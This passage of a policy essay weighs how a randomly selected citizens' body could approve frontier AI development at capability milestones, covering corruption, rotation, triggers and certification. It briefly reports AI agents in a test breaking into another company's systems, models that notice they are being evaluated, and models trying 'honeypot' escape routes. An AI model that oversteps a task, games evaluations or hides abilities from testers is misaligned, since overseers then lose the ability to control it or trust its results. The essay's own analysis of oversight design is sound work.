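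A secret ballot would make individual votes hard to buy, since the company could not check how each member had voted. Athenian panels and courts voted secretly by dropping bronze discs into urns. But the public would not be able to check individual votes either, so members would have only the collective accountability that Nicolaidis describes. A company could also get around the secrecy by hiring former members generously after every approval, regardless of how each had voted.

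The obvious remedy is to ban former members from working for AI companies for several years, but Landa and Pevnick warn that strict rules of this kind change who agrees to serve. A young software engineer might have to give up a career, while a retired teacher would lose nothing. Many people decline even when they would give up little. Internazionale reports that when the Brussels parliament invited 10,000 residents in 2026 to join a committee on rubbish collection that would meet only five times, 760 replied.

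Changing the length of service doesn't fully solve the problem. Long terms give companies time to get to know the members, and short ones leave members dependent on officials who know far more than they do. Landa and Pevnick consider this one of two basic dilemmas for any permanent body chosen by lot. They mention compulsory service as a way to combine strict rules with a representative membership, but reject it as too great a restriction on individual freedom, and compare it to *The Hunger Games*. Their objection seems right for years in a legislature, but ten days of compulsory service on a jury would be no more burdensome than jury duty in a long trial, which many countries already require. Such a short term is possible because the jury would have a single power, whereas nobody could learn to write a country's laws in ten days.

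### Who loses a vote?

The political theorists Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati object to lottocracy on behalf of the people the lottery doesn't pick. In *The Lottocratic Mentality*, which Boston Review quotes approvingly, they argue that voters who choose between parties set limits on how politicians can govern until the next election. Under Guerrero's plan, 9,000 people would make national law and about 99.997% of the population would have no direct influence.

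Guerrero answers that elections are already unequal, because wealthy people influence how others vote and most citizens have no realistic chance of winning office. A lottery gives everyone the same chance. Greene reports that Guerrero puts a person's odds of serving in their lifetime at roughly 12%, and considers this more meaningful than the tiny chance of casting the deciding vote in an election. Guerrero's twenty national legislatures would need only 3,000 new members a year, or 180,000 over sixty years, which is fewer than one American adult in a thousand. The 12% must therefore include many other bodies, presumably state and local ones.

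A milestone body could not use this reply, because almost nobody would ever have a turn to serve. The body imagined here takes in 100 new members a year, so over sixty years 6,000 people would serve in a country of 50 million adults. Fresh juries of 400 people would improve the odds only slightly.

Guerrero also says that people who are not serving could still protest, petition and organise. Boston Review doubts that this would have much effect. If the public is as ignorant and easily manipulated as Guerrero claims, members have no reason to listen to its opinions on policy, and should treat its testimony only as information about how people live. Landemore's theory is less vulnerable to this objection because she wants outsiders to contribute ideas.

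Most of this objection does not apply to a body with a single power. Citizens would keep their equal vote on everything else, including taxes, schools and war. Greene worries that lottocracy would leave mass movements with no organisation through which to pursue reform, but parties would still exist and could campaign about AI as they do about any other subject.

If development needs the body's approval and parliament can still ban it at any time, the remaining loss would fall on citizens who want AI development to continue. They could win an election and still be blocked by 61 of the body's 150 members. Citizens who want it stopped would lose nothing, because they could elect a government that would stop it. Many constitutions also set a higher bar for decisions that are hard to reverse, usually a two-thirds vote in parliament, so there is precedent for treating the two sides differently.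 In those cases, however, elected politicians cast the votes. Parliament could have the right to override a refusal after a public debate, which would restore the majority's power but make the refusal less than binding. Lafont separately objects to asking people to defer to a body they did not choose, an objection about trust more than equality.

### Does a single power make the task simple?

Samuel Bagg, a political scientist at the University of South Carolina, accepts much of the critics' case but still wants to use lotteries. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, he argues that ordinary people would need years of training to write laws independently, and that whoever trained them would gain enormous influence. He would rather have citizen oversight juries answer narrow questions about whether officials have favoured private interests over the public. Each jury would hear an advocate for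 each side, then answer yes or no using standards set in advance by law. Members would need only days to prepare, and service would be compulsory. Some reviews could start automatically, for example whenever officials approved a merger or a defence contract above a certain value, and a capability milestone would be the same kind of trigger.

Bagg also warns that even a chamber that only approves or rejects whole policies has a hard job, because its members need to understand how each policy fits with others. By that standard, a jury is well suited to deciding whether a company gave outside testers the access it promised, but deciding whether development should continue is much closer to legislation. Parliament could narrow the second question by writing a test into the law, such as a rule that the jury must refuse unless the company shows that outside testers can detect dangerous behaviour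 in the new system. This would limit the room for manipulation, but the politicians who wrote the test would have made much of the decision. A broad test, such as harm to the public interest, which Bagg considers suitable for juries reviewing mergers, would leave more of the decision to the members but make their job harder.

Landa and Pevnick doubt that the power to refuse achieves much when somebody else writes the proposals. They discuss a plan by the political theorist John McCormick, under which a chamber chosen by lot could veto one act of Congress a year. Congress could respond by splitting its programme into many small bills. If the chamber can vote on every bill but not amend any, elected legislators only have to offer something slightly better than the status quo. An AI company could similarly offer the smallest safety concession that would win 90 votes. Members who could write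 their own conditions would be in a stronger position, but they would need to know more and would depend more on their advisers.

Landa and Pevnick's other dilemma is that the more a chamber can decide, the more reason there is to corrupt it, while a chamber too weak to be worth corrupting won't change much. Most of the limited bodies they discuss are limited in both the range and the importance of their decisions. A milestone body would decide on only one subject, but every decision would be worth a great deal of money, so on their reasoning the risk of corruption would remain high. They would prefer citizens' verdicts to be information that politicians and voters take seriously but aren't bound by. For AI, the body could publish its vote and parliament would have to answer publicly. Companies would have less reason to buy a verdict like that, but a government that wanted development to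 continue could answer and carry on.

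## Which AI capabilities would trigger a new decision, and who would certify them?

In the imagined cycle, the members meet only after a testing institute reports a milestone and a public office certifies it. Otherwise there is no vote, and the earlier permission continues. A company that expects a refusal could try to win over the members, but it might find it easier to prevent the milestone from being reported or certified.

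### Compute, capability and risk

The simplest trigger is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and places stricter duties on the model's provider. A US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start, so this trigger gives early warning and leaves little room for dispute. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, still call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, and would use it only to identify models that need closer examination.

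A body that met for every model trained with more than 10^25 operations would probably have met dozens of times by now, mostly about systems that worried nobody. A higher threshold can miss the systems that matter, because developers keep getting more capability from the same compute. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, and many with far less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from IT之家.

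The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers set capability triggers by specifying in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. One way to test for this is to have novices simulate the main steps of an attack, with and without the model, and compare how often they succeed. Such a trial takes time, so the trigger may come late. It may not come at all if nobody has written a test for a new ability. It comes too early if a system helps novices in the simulation but would be little help in a real laboratory.

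Regulators in other industries often set limits on risk itself. In US aviation, according to Koessler and colleagues, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. In the UK, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year. A limit for AI might be that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. If the limit on the chance of disaster were 10%, the earlier expert who estimated it at 5% would see no need for a vote, while the one who estimated it at 40% would want one immediately. A limit on risk also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

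Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits to help decide where the capability thresholds should be, then relying mainly on those thresholds. A milestone body could divide its work accordingly. Members would decide how much risk they could accept, and specialists would work out which capability would exceed that limit and propose it as the next milestone. The paper calls regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk limits, but it also recommends a discussion about what society will accept, which an assembly could hold. The weak point is the specialists' step from risk to capability, and members would need to see the reasoning behind it because an overly optimistic assumption could postpone the next vote by a year.

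### Incidents and fixed dates

A serious incident could trigger a new decision without anyone having to forecast the risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. An incident is hard to dismiss, but a decision made afterwards comes too late for anyone already harmed, and would be pointless after a large enough disaster. Somebody also has to find out what happened, which can take time. The attack took place on 11–13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

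An incident can also draw attention to the wrong system. OpenAI says that Astra, the model it was preparing at the time, had no part in the attack, yet Astra's cyber abilities were a much bigger step. The body would meet constantly if minor incidents counted, so the law would have to define a serious incident. Companies would then argue that their incidents didn't meet the definition.

A fixed date is the easiest trigger to verify, but it isn't tied to events. France's bioethics law, for example, came fifteen months before ChatGPT. Dates work better as a backstop. Permission could last until the next milestone or for twelve months, whichever came first, so failure to certify a milestone could delay a vote by at most a year. If development had to stop when permission expired, the companies would have no reason to let the date slip.

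### A limit that companies might share

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed something close to a common milestone. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to agree on a level of loss, along with other measurements, and not to go below it until they can monitor AI well enough. They would then agree on another limit. This resembles renewed authorization, except that the decision to continue would depend on progress in monitoring instead of a vote. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

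The case for the measure is that new abilities have appeared as loss fell. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason step by step. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.7, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. That is a good argument for stopping at a set loss, because the limit would apply even if nobody could name the next dangerous ability and write a milestone for it.

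Pretraining loss would miss much of the recent progress, which came from reinforcement learning and left that loss unchanged. Anthropic's chief science officer gives his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. IT之家 reports that he also compared OpenAI's models.

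| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Limiting pretraining alone might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task.

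Companies could also game the number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that an extremely capable model could surely be built that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, and its high loss would make it look less capable than it is. They still think a limit would be good, though not as good as other proposals for slowing down. Companies also measure loss on different text, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, and a public office would have to run the same test on every company's models.

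Loss is probably most useful as an early warning. A sharp fall would be a reason for the certifier to look for new abilities, and a combined capability score would show gains that loss does not reflect. Kaplan also favours using several measures together, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a record of how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Thresholds the companies write themselves

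OpenAI set out its thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

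When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has to put stronger safeguards in place, but it doesn't have to stop, and it decides whether the safeguards are strong enough. In November, OpenAI gave the Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers the same day, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said the model had helped write working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. There is a reasonable case for letting defenders find such flaws first, but a citizens' body might have wanted to hear the case against the release before agreeing to it.

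Companies can also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, once committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had rewritten the policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, since a pause by one company may only hand the lead to another, but the commitment was supposed to withstand that competitive pressure. OpenAI is also rewriting its rules. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the company warned that Astra might be Critical, said the framework had to cover training as well as release. That change may well make the framework stricter. But milestones that a company can move are not much use to the public, so the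 law or the citizens' body itself would have to set them.

### Astra's 27 days

The Astra case gives some idea of how quickly a company can go from suspecting that a model has reached a threshold to releasing it. On the evening of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused work on the model that did not meet its new security controls, and had automated monitors check Astra's reasoning for risky actions.

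On 1 September OpenAI declared the level reached. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), security experts had watched the model discover unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combine them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. It was the first model to get the rating. OpenAI would not say that day when the public version would arrive (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)). The rollout to selected customers began two days later, AFP reported, which was 27 days after the first public warning.

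The imagined body would need about a month to convene and finish its work, and France's climate convention took almost nine months. If the members had waited for certification on 1 September before starting, Astra would have reached customers before their first meeting. If they had started on 7 August, they would have finished in early September, a few days after the rollout began.

If the default had been to stop, Astra would have had to wait for the members, and that delay would not have been unusual. OpenAI had itself paused its largest training run until 28 August because it wanted better safeguards first. So either the company has to wait or the members have to start work earlier.

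### Setting the trigger ahead of the milestone

If the members need several months for their work, the trigger could come when forecasters expect the milestone to be several months away. Suppose the milestone is a system that can complete a project requiring a month of skilled work, or 160 hours, and the longest project a system can complete doubles every four months, roughly the rate Anthropic gave in June 2026. The trigger would then have to be below 160 hours by the amount of progress expected while the members work.

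| Time the body needs | Trigger, as share of milestone | Project length at the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% | about 135 hours |
| 3 months | 59% | about 95 hours |
| 9 months | 21% | about 34 hours |

For a body as slow as the French convention, the process would have to start when systems could complete less than a working week.

Planners who underestimate the rate of progress will get less warning than they intended. If they wanted three months and assumed a doubling time of seven months, they would set the trigger at about 119 hours. If the true doubling time was four months, the milestone would arrive after only seven weeks. This error is realistic, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before.

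Forecasters can check their methods against past results. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting test scores, some directly from compute or release date and others by first predicting a general measure of ability. But a good forecast of a test score can still miss a sudden change in what a system does. Pachocki says that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when an upgraded model suddenly began answering long-standing questions, one after another.

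A forecast can also come too early, leaving members to judge a system that nobody has built. They could avoid most of this problem by separating learning from voting. They would convene after the forecast, then study the subject and draft conditions while the company was still developing the system. They would vote only after seeing the test results, and with the preparation done, this final stage might take one weekend. If the forecast was wrong, they would have lost only some weekends to a question that could wait.

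Doubt about whether a model has reached a milestone now delays the declaration. It would help if the law also required a vote as soon as a developer could not rule out that the milestone had been reached. To avoid a vote, the developer would have to show that the model had not reached it. In Astra's case, OpenAI was able to say that it could not rule out the Critical level 25 days before it could say that the model had reached it.

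OpenAI has already acted on that principle. It wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High, the level below Critical. It first treated a model as High in February 2026, so a body that began preparing for Critical then would have had nearly seven months.

### What the tests can miss

The best-known measure of how long AI can work unaided comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It estimates the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In May 2026, METR said its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The imagined milestone of 160 hours is ten times longer. To test it, somebody would have to write new month-long projects and pay people to do them to find out how long they take. Fifty projects with three engineers on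 each would use 150 months of skilled work.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the best model scored 43.9% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, when it was published in 2020, and that GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% by 2025. Because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, scores can rise almost no further, and companies have stopped reporting them. Harder tests may not last as long. The best score on the most difficult part of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

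Doubts about a test directly affected the Astra decision. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the model's training data. So it built a new version from 20 recently published flaws, each worth five percentage points. A law that named a particular test would be out of date within a couple of years. It would be better for the law to define the ability and let the certifier choose the test, though this would give the certifier more influence over the result.

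Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and can then behave better than they otherwise would or hide an ability. OpenAI gave its models hacking tasks with "honeypots", tempting routes into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra may respect limits better, as OpenAI believes, but a model that spotted the trap would get the same score. Anthropic's larger recent models do better on automated checks for misaligned behaviour, but IT之家 reports that Kaplan warned their growing awareness of being tested complicates the result.

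Milestones work worst when a model has an ability that tests don't reveal, because the certifier would truthfully report that the model hadn't passed. Testers can reduce this risk by giving the model tools and extra training to bring out everything it can do, and by examining its work in ordinary use. They can't eliminate the risk, which is another reason to set a date for a new decision even if no milestone has been certified.

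### Before training, internal use or release?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by the company's own employees, and another before release. The company's safety advisers may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A citizens' body could hold its milestone vote at either point.

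Testers have the best evidence before release, when they can examine the finished system. But the Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, so a vote on release would not have prevented it. OpenAI says the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

A vote before internal use would come when the model existed but had not yet started to help build its successor. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, and that it wants Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days. The imagined citizens' body could finish comfortably within 60 days, so if Congress passed such a rule, the vote need not add any delay. But the company would have paid for the training by then, and thieves could steal the model even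 if nobody had permission to use it.

Only a vote before training can keep a dangerous system from existing, but members would have the least evidence at that point because they would have to rely on forecasts. The rule would also have to define training to include reinforcement learning. The three Claude Sonnet models became much stronger without any real change in pretraining loss, so if the rule covered only pretraining, a company could make most of its improvements after the vote.

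The members could instead approve training up to a stated level of ability. When the system was ready, the certifier would test it before employees used it for further research. Work would continue without another vote unless the system exceeded the approved level, in which case the decision would return to the members. The members would accept some uncertainty at the start, and the company would risk having to leave an expensive model unused.

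### Who says that a milestone has arrived?

The developer knows its model best and can assess it fastest. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra overnight and announced it, though it could have kept quiet. But the announcement left the company free to choose its response. If a declaration had stopped all training of more capable models, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to interpret "many" hardened systems as more than Astra had broken into. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, consider the similar problem of who should assign AI systems to tiers of public access. They find that developers are fast but not independently checked, and that regulators' rules are authoritative but slow and coarse. They prefer an independent evaluation body of the kind that national AI safety institutes could become.

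A government institute would have the authority to demand tests and could apply the same ones to every company, but it would still depend on the companies for access. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information, and are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. That favours having an institute check a developer's evidence instead of producing all of it. The institute would also answer to ministers, who may be courting the company's investment, so it would need the power to publish its findings without their permission.

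Illinois and California passed laws in 2026 that give outside auditors a role. Auditing suits questions with a clear standard, such as whether a company carried out the tests it promised. But if the standard is the company's own framework, the company can relax it, and a month later an auditor can truthfully report full compliance. Auditors who rely on the company for their fees also have a reason not to annoy it. The state or the citizens' body could choose the auditor and bill the company.

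Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes them among five principles for legislation and says Anthropic has begun to work with them. They could see a training run before it finished, which makes them the best placed to certify a forecast. Anthropic has decided to postpone its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or will see when training starts. Embedded evaluators might also answer that complaint.

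From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR tried something like this when its staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with unprecedented access to internal data. According to their report (published in German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*), they were free to publish their overall conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence they found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

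Members of a milestone body who received only the published version would be in the same position, so at least those with security clearance should see the unredacted evidence. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, nearly three times as long as Astra took to go from warning to rollout. Evaluators who started only when a milestone seemed close would finish too late, so they would have to be on site before then.

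## Can a body whose members keep changing know enough to decide?

Even after eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR's staff found the evidence open to several interpretations. Members of a milestone body would have to judge similar evidence in a few weekends, and some would have joined since the last vote. James Madison recognised this difficulty in the *Federalist* papers, which defended the new US constitution. He wanted legislators to depend closely on the people but thought nobody could legislate competently without some knowledge of the subject.

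Rotation keeps members close to the public. Owen and Smith (2018), in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*, argue that a legislature chosen by lot needs rotating members and limited mandates to achieve political equality and good deliberation. But rotation also means that members tend to leave at about the time they have learned the subject.

### Who would remember the last decision?

OpenAI's first High and first Critical ratings for cybersecurity came about seven months apart in 2026. If the imagined body, which replaces a third of its 150 members by lottery every six months for 18-month terms, had voted on both, usually one lottery would have fallen between the votes and 100 members would have taken part in both. One time in six, the first vote would have come less than a month before a lottery, so two lotteries would have fallen between the votes and only 50 members would have taken part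 in both. The average is about 92 members, or 61%.

If the whole membership changes once a year, either all the members took part in the earlier decision or none did. With milestones seven months apart, the same cohort decides both only if the earlier vote falls in the first five months of its year, a chance of about 42%. When milestones are two years apart, nobody from the earlier vote remains under either design.

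If the gap between votes is shorter than a term, the average share of members who remain from one vote to the next is 1 minus the ratio of the gap to the term. More members therefore remain when terms are longer, which favours Guerrero's three-year terms.

| Rotation | Average share who sat through a vote 7 months earlier | Share who sat through a vote 2 years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone replaced each year | 42% (all or nobody) | 0% |
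| 18-month terms, a third replaced every six months | 61% | 0% |
| Three-year terms, a third replaced each year | 81% | 33% |
| A third replaced after each vote | 67% | 67% |
| A new jury for each vote | 0% | 0% |

The lottery's timing could also change who controls the result. Approval in the imagined body takes 90 votes. If 50 of its 150 members are replaced at once, the 100 who remain can approve a new stage without any newcomers' votes, but if 100 are replaced, the newcomers can approve it by themselves. If the whole membership changed at New Year, a company that had lost a vote in November would have reason to wait until January, because none of the new members would have heard the case against approval.

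Tying rotation to votes instead of the calendar removes that incentive. The Citizens' Council in German-speaking Belgium does something similar, replacing a third of its members after each assembly, according to Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), in *The Ostbelgien Model*. If a third of a milestone body left after each vote, two-thirds of its members would always have sat through the previous one, however long ago it was. But a term would then last for three votes, which is 21 months if milestones come every seven months and six years if they come every two years. Few people would volunteer for six years. A maximum term of three years would solve this, but the body would no longer be guaranteed to keep two-thirds of its members between votes when milestones are rare.

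### What each rotation costs

Replacing everyone at once helps keep the body independent, since no experienced members remain to tell newcomers how things work. But the whole body then has to learn the job at the start of every term. If that took the first three months of a one-year term, one milestone in four would reach a body that wasn't ready.

With staggered terms, experienced members can pass on things that nobody wrote down, such as which witness avoided a question and how firmly the company made a promise. But newcomers then hear about the last vote from the people who cast it, and members who approved a stage in March have a reason to describe it as a success in August.

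Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, set up a Citizens Council in 2002 to advise it on social values. The Council had 30 members, who served three-year terms and met twice a year for three days, according to Participedia. By the fourth meeting, in May 2004, NICE had replaced ten members, drawing lots to decide who left. *Better by design?* (2022), a chapter from a study of the Council, explains that NICE wanted to keep members from becoming institutionalised and losing their common-sense view as they learned about health debates.

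On a body overseeing AI, someone who has listened to engineers for a year may come to treat a 4% chance of disaster as ordinary, while a newcomer may not notice that a 4% estimate rests on a weak test. NICE mixed new and experienced members on its Citizens Council, which seems sensible, but the Council only gave advice, so its mistakes did little harm. Its members weren't chosen purely by lot either. A recruitment company advertised for applicants, then used random selection and telephone interviews, a minister told parliament (Hansard, 2002).

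A council recruited from former assembly members, as in Ostbelgien, starts with people who already know how to deliberate. It also selects for enthusiasm, because its members accepted one invitation and then volunteered for more. Velghe and colleagues, who have observed the system since it began, report that it took some time to establish a healthy turnover of members, partly because Covid made attendance harder. They also found that for most people unused to politics or public speaking, one assembly is not always enough to make them want a larger role.

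Ostbelgien's parliament originally planned one to three citizens' assemblies a year, but following up several sets of recommendations at once proved too much work for the Council and staff. The parliament changed the decree to require five assemblies in each parliamentary term, or about one a year. If each AI milestone needed an assembly, milestones seven months apart would require nearly two a year.

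Voters carry the lightest burden when a separate group prepares the evidence, as Bouricius proposed. Equality by Lot's *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025) makes a similar case for large, short-term juries that choose between options proposed by elected legislators. It argues that longer-serving bodies chosen by lot risk becoming as polarised, insular and corrupt as elected ones, while politicians are good at making proposals and jurors at judging them without partisanship. If a new jury voted at each AI milestone, a company would have little time to influence the jurors but years to influence the group that prepared the evidence. The jurors would also remember nothing from earlier milestones that could expose a slanted account. Letting rival groups each write an option, as competing parties would in the legislators' version,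 gives them a reason to point out what the others left out.

Longer service also means more drop-out. Suppose 2% of members leave early each month, an invented figure but a plausible one given how many people left the first Paris cohort. A one-year term would lose 22% of the people who started it, an 18-month term 30% and a three-year term 52%, while a ten-day jury would lose almost nobody. In the imagined body, drop-out also cuts the average share of members who sat through the earlier decision from 61% to 53%. The people who leave are likely to be those with small children or shift work, so a body may become less representative even if it fills every empty seat. Drawing substitutes from the same age and education groups helps keep the body representative, but they arrive partway through and have the most to catch up on.

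For milestones less than about a year apart, staggered terms look like the best compromise, because most voters will usually remember what the company said last time. When milestones are several years apart, ordinary people wouldn't accept terms long enough to span them. A preparatory group and a new jury would then be at little disadvantage, since a standing body couldn't rely on its members' memory either.

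### What happened when American states limited terms?

The best evidence on how losing experienced members affects a legislature comes from US states. Twenty-one states adopted term limits for legislators in the early 1990s, and fifteen still had them in 2011. Supporters wanted ordinary citizens to replace career politicians, while opponents predicted that inexperienced members would lose power to governors, civil servants and lobbyists. Because many states never adopted limits, researchers could compare states with and without them.

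*The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reviews research on legislatures with term limits. Turnover rose, sometimes sharply. In 2001, 84% of the members of Michigan's upper house were new. Members under term limits knew less about the issues and procedure. Legislators and close observers in states with term limits credited governors and civil servants with more influence than their counterparts in other states did, and legislatures did less to supervise government agencies. Budget records from selected states also showed legislatures losing independence.

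Other studies largely agree that term limits strengthen the executive. Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006), in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, used a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states and found that the limits strengthened governors and the bureaucracy and weakened party leaders and committee chairs. *On the Outside Looking In*, a survey of lobbyists in five states with term limits, found strong agreement that influence had moved from the legislature to the governor and administrative agencies. Most of this evidence is opinion, but lobbyists' work depends on knowing who has influence, and they described the same shift as the legislators.

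The evidence on legislative staff is thinner. In *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, Carey, Niemi and Powell say only that power was "possibly" moving to staff. California's legislatures passed broader and more complicated bills under term limits, perhaps because new members relied more on staff to draft them. Legislatures also hired more experienced staff and set up training programmes. Niemi and Rulison think these steps reduced the damage but did not necessarily make up for the lost time.

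New legislators needed lobbyists more for information but trusted them less, and lobbyists had to keep building new relationships. *K Street on main* (Strickland and Crosson, 2022) measured one result using lists of registered lobbyists from 1986 to 2013. It counted clients as connected if they shared a lobbyist, so a state where a few well-connected lobbyists represented everybody would have many connections. Higher turnover was associated with fewer connections, and so were term limits. In a state with 100 clients and 248 connections, an increase in turnover from 10% to 40% would correspond to a drop to about 181 connections. This suggests that turnover reduces the value of knowing the right legislator.

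The Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Evaluating the Effects of Term Limits on the Michigan Legislature* (2018) was less favorable, concluding that term limits had not ended cosy relationships with lobbyists. Both findings could be right, since clients may spread their business among more lobbyists while each lobbyist stays on good terms with some legislators.

A body of citizens chosen by lot would probably also lose power to permanent officials, and may lose more than state legislatures with term limits did. The people who replaced departing state legislators had as much experience of elected office as new legislators elsewhere, whereas citizens chosen by lot would usually have none. Even the strictest state limits allow six years, four times as long as a term in the imagined body. The body's one advantage would be that its members had to master only one subject, while a state legislator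 may vote on prisons, roads and hospital funding in the same week.

A milestone body would depend on its own secretariat and on the institute that tests the models. If members stopped supervising those offices closely, as term-limited legislators did with state agencies, the offices might make the decision in practice.

Turnover disrupts friendships between lobbyists and members, but it would do less to stop members from depending on what an AI company tells them. The company's main advantage is that it knows more about its model than anybody else does, and a new member needs that information at least as much as an experienced one.

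Niemi and Rulison found no clear sign that term-limited legislatures make better or worse policy. That is mildly reassuring, but a state legislature passes many bills and can fix a bad one the next year, while a milestone body might approve an AI system that nobody can withdraw.

### How much can members learn?

Members' hardest task is deciding which expert to believe, and we can estimate how good at this they need to be. In the earlier example, approving stage B was worth 18.5 if the optimistic expert was right and minus 62 if the pessimistic one was. Suppose each is equally likely to be right, and members approve whenever they find the optimist more convincing. If they pick the right expert with probability q, the average value of their decision is 0.5 × q × 18.5 − 0.5 × (1 − q) × 62. This is above zero only if q is more than about 77%. Below that, members would do better to refuse without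 hearing any evidence.

A group might decide better than its average member, because individual mistakes can cancel out in a vote. But this works only if the mistakes are independent, and 150 people who have heard the same witnesses will tend to make the same mistakes.

There is good evidence that ordinary people can learn facts quickly. Organisers of deliberative polls often test participants before and after a weekend of discussion, and participants usually answer more questions correctly afterwards. These tests mostly cover facts from the briefing material, on which experts agree. They provide little evidence of whether participants could tell a sound risk estimate from a plausible but bad one.

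In 2004, the 160 members of British Columbia's citizens' assembly spent six weekends learning how electoral systems turn votes into seats, then held public hearings and met again to deliberate. They voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote, a fairly complicated system in which voters rank candidates. The members evidently understood a technical subject well enough to reach a firm conclusion. However, electoral systems don't change while people study them, and any member could look up how one had worked in another country. A body approving AI development would be studying a changing subject, with no record of how a system more capable than any existing one had behaved.

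Members of NICE's Council have been able to question a technical measure as well as learn it. NICE compares treatments using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which combines how long patients live with how good their health is. Members began with only a two-day induction, but in one report they asked for a thorough review of the QALY and the questionnaire behind it. They wanted the ratings to better reflect the social side of illness and the views of people who had lived with the conditions. This is a reasonable criticism about values, the part of the subject on which members are best placed to correct specialists.

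*Better by design?* also reports encouraging results from measurements of the Council's second and third meetings. It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from members' growing experience, because NICE and the facilitators had changed the format in the meantime, partly in response to the researchers' feedback.

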